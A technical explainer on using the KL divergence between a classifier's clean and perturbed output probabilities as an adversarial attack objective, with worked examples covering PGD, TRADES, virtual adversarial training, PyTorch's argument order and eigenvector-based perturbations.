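# KL divergence between clean and perturbed outputs as an attack objective for classifiers

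## Classifiers, adversarial examples and the KL divergence

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Neural networks classify ordinary photographs very accurately, but an attacker can often make one fail by altering a photograph so slightly that a person would not notice. To find such an alteration, the attacker searches for a small change that maximises some quantity, usually the classifier's error measured against the correct answer. The attacker can instead maximise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the classifier's output probabilities before and after the change, which does not require knowing the correct answer. However, the probabilities can change a lot without changing the classifier's decision.

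### From logits to a label

Three classes (cat, dog and fox) are enough to show the parts. The numbers in this example and the later ones that build on it are made up.

For a given picture, the network computes one score per class, called a logit. The logits might be 1.79 for cat, 1.10 for dog and 0 for fox. Logits can be any real numbers and have no fixed sum. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Here that gives 5.99, 3.00 and 1.00, with a total of 9.99, so the probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, which here is cat, with dog second.

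Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the largest logit is enough to determine the label. The probabilities also reflect the classifier's confidence. Doubling all three logits changes the output to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The label is still cat, but the classifier is much more confident.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes an adversarial example as a sample whose classification an attacker can change, often with a minimal perturbation, while people still recognise the original class. The idea is older than deep learning, as researchers demonstrated it on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups independently showed how to use gradients to find such examples for linear models and neural networks.

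*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) formally defines a successful perturbation. Given an input x with correct label y and a set of allowed perturbations, a perturbation δ succeeds if it belongs to the set and the highest-scoring class for x + δ is not y. Since y is the correct label rather than the classifier's prediction for the clean input, a perturbation of zero already succeeds if the classifier gets the clean input wrong. A label flip is a change in the predicted label, whatever the correct label is. The two notions agree when the classifier gets the clean input right.

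The allowed set is usually everything within some distance of x, called the perturbation budget. The standard example is for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. Each pixel has three colour values, stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the usual budget is 8/255 in the maximum norm. The attacker may therefore change all 3,072 values in an image, but each by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. Croce and colleagues use this budget for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Earlier researchers chose these budgets so that the true label should not change under any allowed perturbation.

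Budgets can be compared directly only if they use the same norm. RobustBench also has a CIFAR-10 ranking with a budget of 0.5 in the Euclidean norm, on pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Although 8/255, or 0.031, is a much smaller number, an attacker who changes all 3,072 values by that amount makes a change of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean budget.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a specific wrong label the attacker chose in advance, such as fox. From here on, we assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's architecture and parameters and can therefore compute gradients.

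### Projected gradient descent

The standard search procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the default both for attacking networks and for training them. For a budget in the maximum norm it goes like this:

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the clean image.
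2. Run the network on the current image and compute the attack loss. Most often this is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. Its sign tells whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.
4. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
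5. Move any value that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection. Do the same for values below 0 or above 255.
6. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

In one line, with Π for the projection and L for the loss:

x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(gradient of L at x_now) )

Follow a single pixel value. It is 120 in the clean image, so with a budget of 8 it may range from 112 to 128. Suppose it starts at 125, the step is 2, and the gradient stays positive. The value goes to 127, then to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128, and there it stays. (The word "descent" is confusing, since the procedure climbs. Climbing a loss is the same as descending its negative.)

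Attacks with more steps can lower a classifier's accuracy further. Mądry and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network against 7 steps of size 2, and it classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. A single step of size 8 reduced this to 56.1%, 7 smaller steps to 50.0%, and 20 steps to 45.8%. Seven steps may be less effective than 20 partly because they cover only 14 units, while the allowed range is 16 units wide, so a value that starts at one edge cannot reach the other. Testers have since used more steps. The default settings in *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, keep the budget of 8/255 and the step of 2/255 but run 100 steps.

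### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right after the attack. Ideally it would count only the inputs that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget, but computing that is intractable in general. An actual attack therefore gives only an upper bound, which a better attack can lower.

Some attacks give a looser bound than others. In their April 2026 conference paper *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity ran several versions of PGD with automatic step sizes on the same CIFAR-10 network. An untargeted attack on the cross-entropy left the network with a robust accuracy of 70.28%. A targeted attack, which tries several wrong labels in turn and took about seven times as long, left 67.29%. The second figure is lower because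 the targeted attack found adversarial examples that the untargeted one missed.

Adversarial training means running such an attack during training and teaching the network to label the perturbed images correctly. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem, in which the attack maximises the loss over perturbations and training adjusts the network's parameters to minimise that maximum.

Classifiers can be made more robust to adversarial examples, but they tend to lose accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench ranking, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary classifiers. The most robust model has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255. Its accuracy on clean images is 93.6%, against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

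### The KL divergence

Write p for the clean output, meaning the softmax probabilities on the unperturbed input, and q for the perturbed output, the probabilities that the same network gives to the perturbed input. The KL divergence of p from q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

where the sum runs over the classes. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat; one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

Suppose a perturbation moves the output of the cat-dog-fox classifier from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to (0.50, 0.10, 0.40).

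| Class | p | q | p/q | ln(p/q) | p · ln(p/q) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.182 | 0.109 |
| dog | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 1.099 | 0.330 |
| fox | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −1.386 | −0.139 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.300 |

The divergence is 0.300 nats. Most of it comes from the dog class, which lost two thirds of its probability. The probability of fox changed by more in absolute terms, but it increased, so its term is negative.

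The KL divergence is never negative, although individual terms in its sum can be, and it is zero only when p and q are equal. This follows from the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1, which holds for all positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Substituting t = q/p, multiplying by p and summing over the classes gives −KL(p‖q) ≤ Σq − Σp = 1 − 1 = 0. So KL(p‖q) ≥ 0, and equality requires q = p for every class.

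*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) also gives a sharper bound, Pinsker's inequality. The divergence is at least V²/2, where V is the sum of the absolute differences between p and q. In the table, V is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the divergence must be at least 0.18.

The KL divergence isn't symmetric. Exchanging p and q in the example gives about 0.35 nats instead of 0.30. KL(p‖q), with the clean output as the reference, is the forward KL, and KL(q‖p) is the reverse KL. Van Erven and Harremoës treat the KL divergence as the member of order 1 in a family called the Rényi divergences, of which only the member of order 1/2 is symmetric.

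The KL divergence also has no upper limit, although in theory it is always finite because softmax never returns an exact zero. In the dog row, each time q shrinks by a factor of ten, the term grows by 0.3 × ln 10, or about 0.69 nats, and q can keep shrinking indefinitely.

### A label flip is a different goal

A KL attack searches for the allowed perturbation that maximises the KL divergence between p and q. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, built a training method on this idea. They looked for the direction that most changes the output distribution, whereas the usual adversarial direction is the one that most reduces the probability of the correct label. Their direction can also be found for unlabelled pictures, because the network's own clean output replaces the missing label, which is why the method is called "virtual". TRADES, a widely used form of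 adversarial training, also uses a KL attack in its inner loop.

PGD can increase the KL divergence much as it increases the cross-entropy. But an attacker usually wants to change the predicted label, which depends only on which probability is the largest, while the divergence depends on all of them.

In the table the output moved by 0.300 nats and the label is still cat, at 0.50 against 0.40 for fox. A different perturbation moves the output to (0.44, 0.46, 0.10), which changes the label to dog. Its forward KL is 0.186 − 0.128 + 0, or 0.058 nats, less than a fifth as much. A search that maximises the forward KL would therefore prefer the first perturbation, even though only the second changes the label. Because the dog term can grow without limit while cat stays at 0.50, even a very high divergence doesn't guarantee that the label has changed. A margin loss avoids this problem by comparing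 the logit of the given label with the highest logit among the other labels.

### Distributions over labels, distributions over images

In a KL attack, the KL divergence compares two distributions over labels, p and q, for the same picture before and after it is changed. For CIFAR-10, each distribution is a list of ten numbers, so the divergence is a sum of ten terms. Some other work on adversarial examples uses the KL divergence to compare something else.

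In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) use two distributions over images. The "distance" distribution is concentrated around the original picture, and the "victim" distribution gives high density to images on which the classifier has a high loss. Adversarial examples come from the region where the two overlap, so the defender trains the network to push the distributions apart. Training maximises the KL divergence between them minus the logarithm of a normalising constant. Raising this quantity raises a lower bound on what Zhang et al. call probabilistic robustness, the probability that a randomly drawn perturbation fails to fool the classifier. Here the defender wants a larger value, whereas in a KL attack the attacker does.

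Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, use the same two kinds of distribution from the attacker's side. They widen the distance distribution from one picture to a whole concept, such as one particular corgi in many poses and places. Under a mild condition, this reduces the divergence between the victim and distance distributions, which helps this attacker, and their attacks succeed more often. Because these distributions are over images, the divergence is an integral over all possible images instead of a sum of ten terms, and both groups have to estimate such quantities by sampling.

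## Writing the loss: order of the arguments, gradients and missing labels

To turn a cross-entropy attack into a KL attack, the attacker only has to replace the cross-entropy with KL(p‖q) in step 2 of PGD. This makes little difference for images that the network classifies with high confidence, but a considerable difference for those it classifies with low confidence.

### Forward KL as a cross-entropy

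Since ln(p/q) = ln p − ln q, the forward KL splits into two sums:

KL(p‖q) = (−Σ p ln q) − (−Σ p ln p)

The first bracket is the cross-entropy of q against p. An ordinary label gives weight 1 to one class and 0 to the others, so the cross-entropy reduces to minus the logarithm of that class's probability. Here p acts as a "soft" label that spreads the weight over all the classes. The second bracket is the entropy of p, which measures how evenly the clean output is spread over the classes.

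For the perturbation that moved the cat-dog-fox output from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to (0.50, 0.10, 0.40), the cross-entropy is 1.198 nats and the entropy of the clean output is 0.898 nats. The difference is the KL divergence of 0.300 nats from the earlier table.

The attacker changes the picture, which changes q, but p is computed from the clean picture and stays fixed. The entropy of p is therefore 0.898 at every step of the attack, and its gradient is zero. This makes maximising the forward KL equivalent to maximising the soft-label cross-entropy. Chyou, Su and Hsu (2023), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Detection without Extra Model*, also point out that the two losses have the same gradient, although they mean different things in information theory.

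This doesn't work for the reverse KL, which equals −Σ q ln p minus the entropy of q, because the entropy of q changes with the picture. An attacker can increase the reverse KL by moving probability to classes that were unlikely under p, and also by making the output more concentrated. Unlike the forward KL, the reverse KL has a maximum, reached when q puts all its probability on the class least likely under p. In the example that class is fox, and the maximum is ln(1/0.10), or 2.30 nats.

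### The gradients

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to a pixel value is a sum over the classes. Each term is the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's logit z_i, computed on the perturbed image, times the gradient of z_i with respect to the pixel. The choice of loss affects only the first factor, which acts as a weight for each class. The attack pushes logits with positive weights up and those with negative weights down.

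Softmax gives ln q_k = z_k − ln Σ exp(z_i). Differentiating with respect to z_j gives 1[j = k] − q_j, where 1[j = k] equals 1 if j and k are the same class and 0 otherwise. In the forward KL only the cross-entropy part depends on z, so the weight on class j is

−Σ_k p_k (1[j = k] − q_j) = q_j − p_j

where the last step uses the fact that p sums to 1. With an ordinary label y in place of p, the same calculation gives the weight for the cross-entropy attack, q_j − 1[j = y]. Chyou and colleagues state it in this form, as softmax output minus label.

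For the reverse KL, q appears both inside and outside the logarithm. The derivative of q_k with respect to z_j is q_k(1[j = k] − q_j), and the product rule gives

Σ_k q_k (1[j = k] − q_j) (ln(q_k/p_k) + 1)

The "+ 1" drops out, because probabilities always sum to 1 and their changes must cancel. What remains is q_j(ln(q_j/p_j) − KL(q‖p)).

The next table gives the weights for two made-up pictures. The uncertain one is the example used earlier, with p = (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and q = (0.50, 0.10, 0.40). The confident one has p = (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) and, after a perturbation, q = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). The cross-entropy rows use the label cat.

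| Picture | Loss | cat | dog | fox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertain | Forward KL | −0.100 | −0.200 | 0.300 |
| Uncertain | Reverse KL | −0.268 | −0.145 | 0.413 |
| Uncertain | Cross-entropy | −0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| Confident | Forward KL | −0.280 | 0.235 | 0.045 |
| Confident | Reverse KL | −0.644 | 0.558 | 0.086 |
| Confident | Cross-entropy | −0.300 | 0.250 | 0.050 |

PGD in the maximum norm uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so the step depends only on the proportions within a row, and multiplying the whole row by a positive number would not change it.

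### Confident and uncertain pictures

On the confident picture, the proportions are almost the same for all three losses. Relative to the weight on cat, the weight on dog is 0.84 for the forward KL, 0.83 for the cross-entropy and 0.87 for the reverse KL. The forward KL is close to the cross-entropy because their weights differ by 1[j = y] − p_j. If y is the predicted label, no entry of that difference can be larger in magnitude than 1 − p_y, which is 0.02 at a confidence of 0.98.

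So on a confident picture, a forward KL attack is nearly a cross-entropy attack on the predicted label. The match is poor in the first few steps, though, while q is still close to p and the weights q − p are themselves tiny. (At the clean picture they are exactly zero, so the search needs a push to get started.)

On the uncertain picture, the cross-entropy attack lowers cat and raises both of its rivals. The forward KL attack lowers dog and gives it twice the weight of cat, even though dog is already down to 0.10 and cat is the class a rival must overtake. This happens because the weight on each class is q_j − p_j, the change in its probability since the start, so the attack pushes every class further in the direction it has already moved.

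That can favour the predicted label. If the search reaches q = (0.70, 0.10, 0.20), the forward KL weights are (0.10, −0.20, 0.10), so the attack pushes the cat logit up. A cross-entropy attack on cat never does this, because q_cat − 1 is always negative.

### The order of the arguments in papers

Forward and reverse KL are different losses, so an attacker repeating a published attack has to know which one it used. The formulas in papers are a poor guide, since descriptions of TRADES alone contain several versions.

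Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They write the attack loss as L(f(X), f(X′)), where f(X) is the clean output, f(X′) is the perturbed output and L is a general loss. They note that the two outputs can be exchanged. In their experiments, L is the cross-entropy.

Zhang and colleagues remark that the clean picture minimises the attack loss and has zero gradient. This is correct if the clean output is the soft label, and also for either KL divergence. It is false if the attack loss follows the order of their other loss term, L(f(X), Y), which has the network's output first and the label second. The perturbed output would then be the label, which gives −Σ q ln p. With p = (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), the gradient weights of that loss at q = p are about (−0.23, 0.09, 0.14), and its minimum puts all the probability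 on cat.

Later papers put the perturbed output first. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) write the TRADES term as a divergence with arguments f(x + δ) and f(x). In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) use the double bar, KL(p(x_adv)‖p(x)), which in standard notation is the reverse KL.

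The appendix of *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, by Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), uses both orders. It gives the loss with the perturbed output first, but a few lines later defines it as the sum of p(x) ln(p(x)/p(x̃)), where x̃ is the perturbed picture, which is the forward KL, with the clean output first.

### What the code computes

Zhang and colleagues released their code for PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. PyTorch's *KLDivLoss* takes two arguments, called input and target, and computes

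target × (ln target − input)

for each class. The input must already be a logarithm. With ln q as the input and p as the target, each term is p(ln p − ln q), and the sum over the classes is the forward KL. The first argument in the code is therefore the second argument in KL(p‖q). The documentation warns about this difference and explains that all PyTorch losses take the model's output first and the data second. The function form, PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.kl_div*, has the same order.

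The TRADES attack loop computes the forward KL by passing the logarithm of the perturbed output first and the clean output second. A PyTorch user posted such a loop in the forum thread *Different behavior of auto grad on PyTorch1.0 and >=1.1* while moving it to a newer version of the library. Torchattacks, a library of ready-made attacks, includes the TRADES attack as TPGD, which uses the same argument order and also computes the forward KL.

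Copying the arguments from PyTorch code into a formula without swapping them turns KL(p‖q) into KL(q‖p). This probably explains the reverse notation in some papers, but I would not assume it does in every case. Gowal and colleagues, for example, wrote their code in JAX, so PyTorch's convention does not show which divergence they used.

Two further mistakes are easy to make with this function. The first is to pass q instead of ln q. In the uncertain example, this gives −0.898 − 0.370, or about −1.27. The program doesn't crash, and the attack may seem to work, since raising this quantity still moves probability away from the classes that p favours. But a KL divergence cannot be negative, so printing the value exposes the error.

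By default, PyTorch's KL divergence loss divides by the number of pictures times the number of classes, which would turn the 0.300 nats of the three-class example into 0.100. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the reported value would be a tenth of the correct one. The setting "batchmean" divides only by the number of pictures, as the definition requires. Since PGD with sign steps does not depend on the scale of the gradient, both settings produce the same perturbations, apart from rounding, and only the divergence reported under the default is wrong.

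### Holding the clean output fixed

The soft-label argument assumed that p is constant, so the code must treat it as constant too. Torchattacks computes the clean logits once, before the first step, and detaches them so that PyTorch treats them as constants when it computes gradients. The loop in the forum thread runs the clean picture through the network again at every step, but computes the gradient only with respect to the perturbed picture. Both approaches give the same attack as long as the network always returns the same output for the same input. Recomputing p takes an extra pass through the network per step, and if the network has random parts that are still switched on, such as dropout, p changes during the search.

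A worse error is to compute p from the current perturbed picture. Then p equals q at every step, so the weights q − p are all zero and no step changes the picture.

Holding p fixed applies only to the attack. When TRADES then updates the network's parameters, both outputs depend on them, and Zhang and colleagues differentiate through both.

### Attacking without the true label

The KL attack needs no true labels, so a tester can run it on unlabelled camera footage and measure how much small perturbations change the output. Torchattacks accepts labels for its KL attack but ignores them. Zhang and colleagues point out that TRADES can use unlabelled images in training for the same reason.

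An attacker without labels can also run an ordinary cross-entropy attack on the predicted label instead of using the KL divergence. When the classifier is confident about the clean image, the two attacks are nearly the same because their gradients are nearly equal. When it is uncertain, the KL attack uses the whole clean output, while the cross-entropy attack uses only the top class.

If the classifier gets the clean picture right, the predicted label is the true label, and leaving out the true label loses nothing. The trouble starts when the classifier is wrong. Suppose that the picture with clean output (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) actually shows a dog. The classifier calls it a cat, so moving away from the clean output can mean moving towards the correct answer. Here are three outputs that perturbations might produce:

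| Output (cat, dog, fox) | Forward KL | Cross-entropy, true label dog | Predicted label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean: (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0 | 1.20 | cat, wrong |
| A: (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) | 0.21 | 0.51 | dog, right |
| B: (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.03 | 1.61 | cat, wrong |
| C: (0.75, 0.05, 0.20) | 0.33 | 3.00 | cat, wrong |

If the budget allows A and B but not C, a KL attack ends at A and corrects the classifier's mistake, while a cross-entropy attack with the true label ends at B and makes the mistake worse. The gradients differ in the same way. At q = (0.50, 0.40, 0.10), on the way to A, the forward KL weights are (−0.10, 0.10, 0), which raise dog and lower cat. The cross-entropy weights with label dog are (0.50, −0.60, 0.10), which raise cat and lower dog.

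The KL attack doesn't always correct the mistake. If C is within the budget, it has the largest divergence of the three, and both attacks choose it. The KL attack seems most likely to correct the mistake when the classifier is confidently wrong and the correct class has the second-highest probability. It is then almost a cross-entropy attack on the wrong label, and much of the probability taken from that label may go to the right one.

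The better-known CIFAR-10 network of Zhang and colleagues classified 84.92% of the clean test images correctly, so a KL attack starts from a wrong prediction on about 1,500 of the 10,000. The attack can change some of these predictions to the correct label, and a tester who scored only the perturbed images would count each of those as a success for the classifier. The classifier has already failed on such an image at a perturbation of zero, so the tester should count an image as a success only if the classifier labels both the clean and the perturbed version correctly.

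The KL attack therefore tests whether a prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example. The inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, the true label switches between negative and positive at every interval of length ε, and the attacker may move a point by up to ε. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong on half of the points, but no perturbation changes its prediction. If its output probabilities are also constant, the KL divergence is zero for every perturbation. The ideal classifier labels every clean point correctly, but the attacker can change its prediction on all of them.

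This is why TRADES combines its KL term with an ordinary cross-entropy on the true labels. For unlabelled pictures, Raghunathan and colleagues replaced the missing label with a pseudo-label, the prediction of a separate network trained in the ordinary way. Their KL term for these pictures also takes its reference from that network. The attack generally no longer starts from a zero gradient, because the two networks can give different outputs for the clean picture.

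They compared this with an earlier method that used the same unlabelled CIFAR-10-like images but only trained the network to give stable outputs on them. That method reached 56.5% robust accuracy and 83.2% clean accuracy, close to the 55.4% and 84.0% of TRADES without unlabelled images. With pseudo-labels, TRADES reached 63.1% and 89.7%.

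## Starting and steering the search

If a KL attack starts from the clean image and uses the network's clean output as the reference, the initial gradient is zero, so every round of PGD returns the same image. The attacker therefore needs another way to take the first step. That step can also determine whether the search then lowers or raises the network's confidence in its label.

### Why the first gradient is zero

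At the clean picture, q equals p, so the divergence is at its minimum, where a smooth function has zero slope. The weights q_j − p_j on the logits are also all zero there.

The cross-entropy attack doesn't have this problem. For the clean output (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and the label cat, its weights at the clean picture are (−0.40, 0.30, 0.10).

On a real computer, the gradient may not be exactly zero even when the clean and perturbed logits are identical, because standard code computes p and q by slightly different sequences of operations. Near that point, the rounding error can also exceed the true gradient. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) describe both problems in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* for the soft-label cross-entropy, which has the same gradient as the forward KL. In one example, two of three logits differ by a ten-millionth, and standard 32-bit code makes the second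 entry of the gradient almost three times too small and gives the third the wrong sign.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a rounding error of 10⁻⁸, which is harmless for most purposes, moves a pixel value by a full step. If a tester forgot the random start, the attack could therefore leave the clean picture in a meaningless direction and then increase the KL divergence normally. Restarts would add nothing, because they would usually reproduce the same rounding errors and the same first step.

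### A small random push

The usual remedy is to start slightly away from the clean picture, which makes q differ from p just enough to give PGD a gradient to follow. The TRADES attack of Zhang and colleagues does this by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The noise moves a typical value by about a quarter of one of the 255 brightness levels. For CIFAR-10, they then ran PGD for 10 steps with a budget of 0.031 and a step size of 0.007, seven times the noise's standard deviation.

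Mądry and colleagues start the search at a random point anywhere within the perturbation budget, which also avoids the zero gradient at the clean input. These starting points lie much further apart than points close to the clean input, so restarts are more likely to explore different parts of the budget.

Adding a cross-entropy term to the attack loss also gets the search started. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, maximise the sum of the cross-entropy on the true label and the KL divergence. The KL term has zero gradient at the clean image, so the first step is an ordinary cross-entropy step. They also add the 0.001 noise, although the search can start without it. The cross-entropy term means that the attack requires a label again, although the predicted label would suffice.

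### Using the curvature

Instead of waiting for noise to create a slope, an attacker can work out in which direction the divergence curves upwards most steeply. Let u_k be the change in the logit of class k. Softmax multiplies each clean probability by exp(u_k) and divides by the new total, so q_k = p_k exp(u_k) / Σ p_j exp(u_j). Putting this into the definition of the forward KL gives

KL(p‖q) = ln Σ p_k exp(u_k) − Σ p_k u_k

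This is exact. For small changes it is approximately

½ [ Σ p_k u_k² − (Σ p_k u_k)² ]

which is half the variance of the logit changes, with the classes weighted by p. Adding the same amount to every logit has no effect, as it should.

To get from logits to pixels we need the Jacobian J, a table with one row per class and one column per pixel value that holds the gradients of the logits. A small perturbation δ changes the logits by about Jδ, so

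KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ, with H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence at the clean picture. The curvature of the logits themselves does not appear in it, because it enters multiplied by the weights q − p, which are zero at that point.

H is also the Fisher information matrix. Fisher information usually measures how strongly a distribution depends on a model's parameters, but here the pixel values take the place of the parameters.

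Among all perturbations of Euclidean length ε, the one that maximises δᵀHδ points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue λ, and the divergence is then about ½λε². (An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor.) For a CIFAR-10 picture H has 3,072 rows and columns, and for an ImageNet photograph it is far too large to store. Miyato and colleagues avoid building it by using power iteration:

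1. Pick a random direction d of length 1.
2. Move the clean picture by ξd, where ξ is a very small number, and compute the gradient of the KL divergence there.
3. Rescale this gradient to length 1 and make it the new d.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, K times in all.
5. Use εd as the perturbation.

Because the gradient at the clean picture is zero, the gradient at ξd is about ξHd, so one backward pass multiplies d by H. Each multiplication stretches the part of d along the top eigenvector more than the rest, until that part dominates. Miyato and colleagues call the result the virtual adversarial perturbation. They set ξ to 10⁻⁶ and found that one multiplication (K = 1) was enough. The earlier paper *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) mentions that Hd can be computed exactly, but uses the approximation because the exact method was awkward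 to program in some libraries of the time.

With K = 1, the method is very similar to using a random start. It takes the gradient at a small random offset, as the first step of the TRADES attack does. It then moves to the edge of a Euclidean budget in one step, while PGD recomputes the gradient after every step.

A small calculation shows how much one round can depend on luck. Take an imaginary classifier whose three inputs are its logits, so that J drops out, with the clean output (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). Then H is

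| | cat | dog | fox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 0.24 | −0.18 | −0.06 |
| dog | −0.18 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| fox | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.09 |

The matrix's largest eigenvalue is 0.407, with eigenvector (0.74, −0.67, −0.08). Starting from d = (0, 1, 0), one round gives (−0.65, 0.75, −0.11), and a small perturbation in this direction reaches 97% of the largest possible divergence. Starting from (0, 0, 1), one round reaches only 38%, and three rounds reach 92%. Miyato and colleagues judged K by the accuracy of the networks they trained, so their result does not show that one round gives the strongest attack.

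If ξ is too small, rounding can erase most of the perturbation. A random direction of length 1 across 3,072 pixel values changes a typical value by 0.018, and multiplying by ξ = 10⁻⁶ reduces that change to 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. For pixel values between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so most of these changes would round away. A tester with pixel values on that scale should use a larger ξ or 64-bit arithmetic.

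Wei and colleagues find the eigenvector another way, using the fact that H is built from only one gradient per class. They find the top eigenvector of a matrix with one row and column per class, then convert it into an image-sized direction. For CIFAR-10 this takes ten gradients and a 10-by-10 matrix, but the number of gradients grows with the number of classes.

IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox also includes the virtual adversarial perturbation, alongside attacks designed to produce a wrong label. In *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) warn that the method is "not intended to create adversarial samples resulting in misclassification". It is meant to produce training examples that make the network's output smoother around each picture.

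### The same value for a perturbation and its negative

Replacing δ with −δ leaves δᵀHδ unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel, so both perturbations have the same divergence to second order. In the three-class example, the top eigenvector raises the cat logit and lowers the dog logit, which makes the classifier more confident that the picture shows a cat. Its negative does the opposite and moves the classifier towards dog.

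Power iteration returns whichever of the two opposite directions is closer to its random starting direction, and the two are equally likely. In the example, starting from (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1) leads to the direction that lowers the probability of cat, and starting from (1, 0, 0) leads to the one that raises it.

*The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2018) describes a one-step spectral attack that moves the picture once, along the top eigenvector of H. The algorithm then computes the loss on the correct label for the perturbed picture and reverses the perturbation if the loss has not risen.

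One experiment compared the attack with the fast gradient method, which takes one step along the gradient of the labelled loss. For each picture, the experiment searched for the smallest perturbation, by Euclidean length on pixel values from 0 to 1, that changed the network's prediction.

| Data and network | Fooled, gradient | Fooled, spectral | Mean smallest length, gradient | Mean smallest length, spectral |
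| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), LeNet-5 | 94.98% | 95.68% | 2.11 | 1.80 |
| CIFAR-10, small VGG | 95.21% | 97.85% | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 100% | 100% | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The spectral attack did at least as well on every measure, though on ImageNet the difference is negligible. But these results are not evidence for KL divergence alone as an attack loss, because the attack used the divergence only to find a line through the clean image and relied on the correct label to choose the direction along it. Zhao and colleagues report no version without the label check, and with a random sign about half of the perturbations would have started in the wrong direction.

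The sign can be chosen without the true label. In *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022) try both signs and keep the one that gives the originally predicted class the lower probability. This is slightly safer than Zhao and colleagues' rule, which keeps the first sign when both raise the loss, even if the second raises it more.

Wei and colleagues also use the top eigenvector to make training examples, but their printed algorithm has no check. It moves every pixel value by the full budget according to the sign of the eigenvector's entry, and the eigenvector's own sign is arbitrary. Some of the resulting pictures may therefore be easier to classify than the clean ones. (Under a maximum-norm budget this also isn't the exact maximiser of the quadratic form, since the eigenvector solves the Euclidean problem.)

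Even with the right sign, a single straight step can fail to change the label when the network's response changes quickly within the budget. Tron and colleagues show this with a small network trained on the XOR function, where opposite corners of a square have the same label. Near the centre, a straight step can cross the region with the other label and end near the opposite corner, leaving the label unchanged. They therefore use 60% of the budget for one eigenvector step, recompute the eigenvector there, and use the rest for a second step. On XOR, the two-step attack raised the fooling rate over the single step by up to half a percentage point overall and by almost one point near the centre. On MNIST, the gain was largest for medium budgets.

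### A two-class example

We can follow the whole search by hand in a two-class model with a linear logit. Let z be the logit of class A minus the logit of class B, so the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose this probability is 0.6 on the clean input, which gives z ≈ 0.405, and the budget lets the attacker move z by up to 1 in either direction.

| | Raise z by 1 | Lower z by 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
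| Probability of A | 0.803 | 0.356 |
| Predicted label | A | B |
| Forward KL, exact | 0.109 | 0.123 |
| Forward KL, quadratic approximation | 0.120 | 0.120 |

With two classes, the quadratic approximation is ½p(1 − p) times the square of the change in z, which gives 0.120 on both sides. The exact divergence is slightly higher on the side where the label flips, so the perturbation that maximizes it also flips the label.

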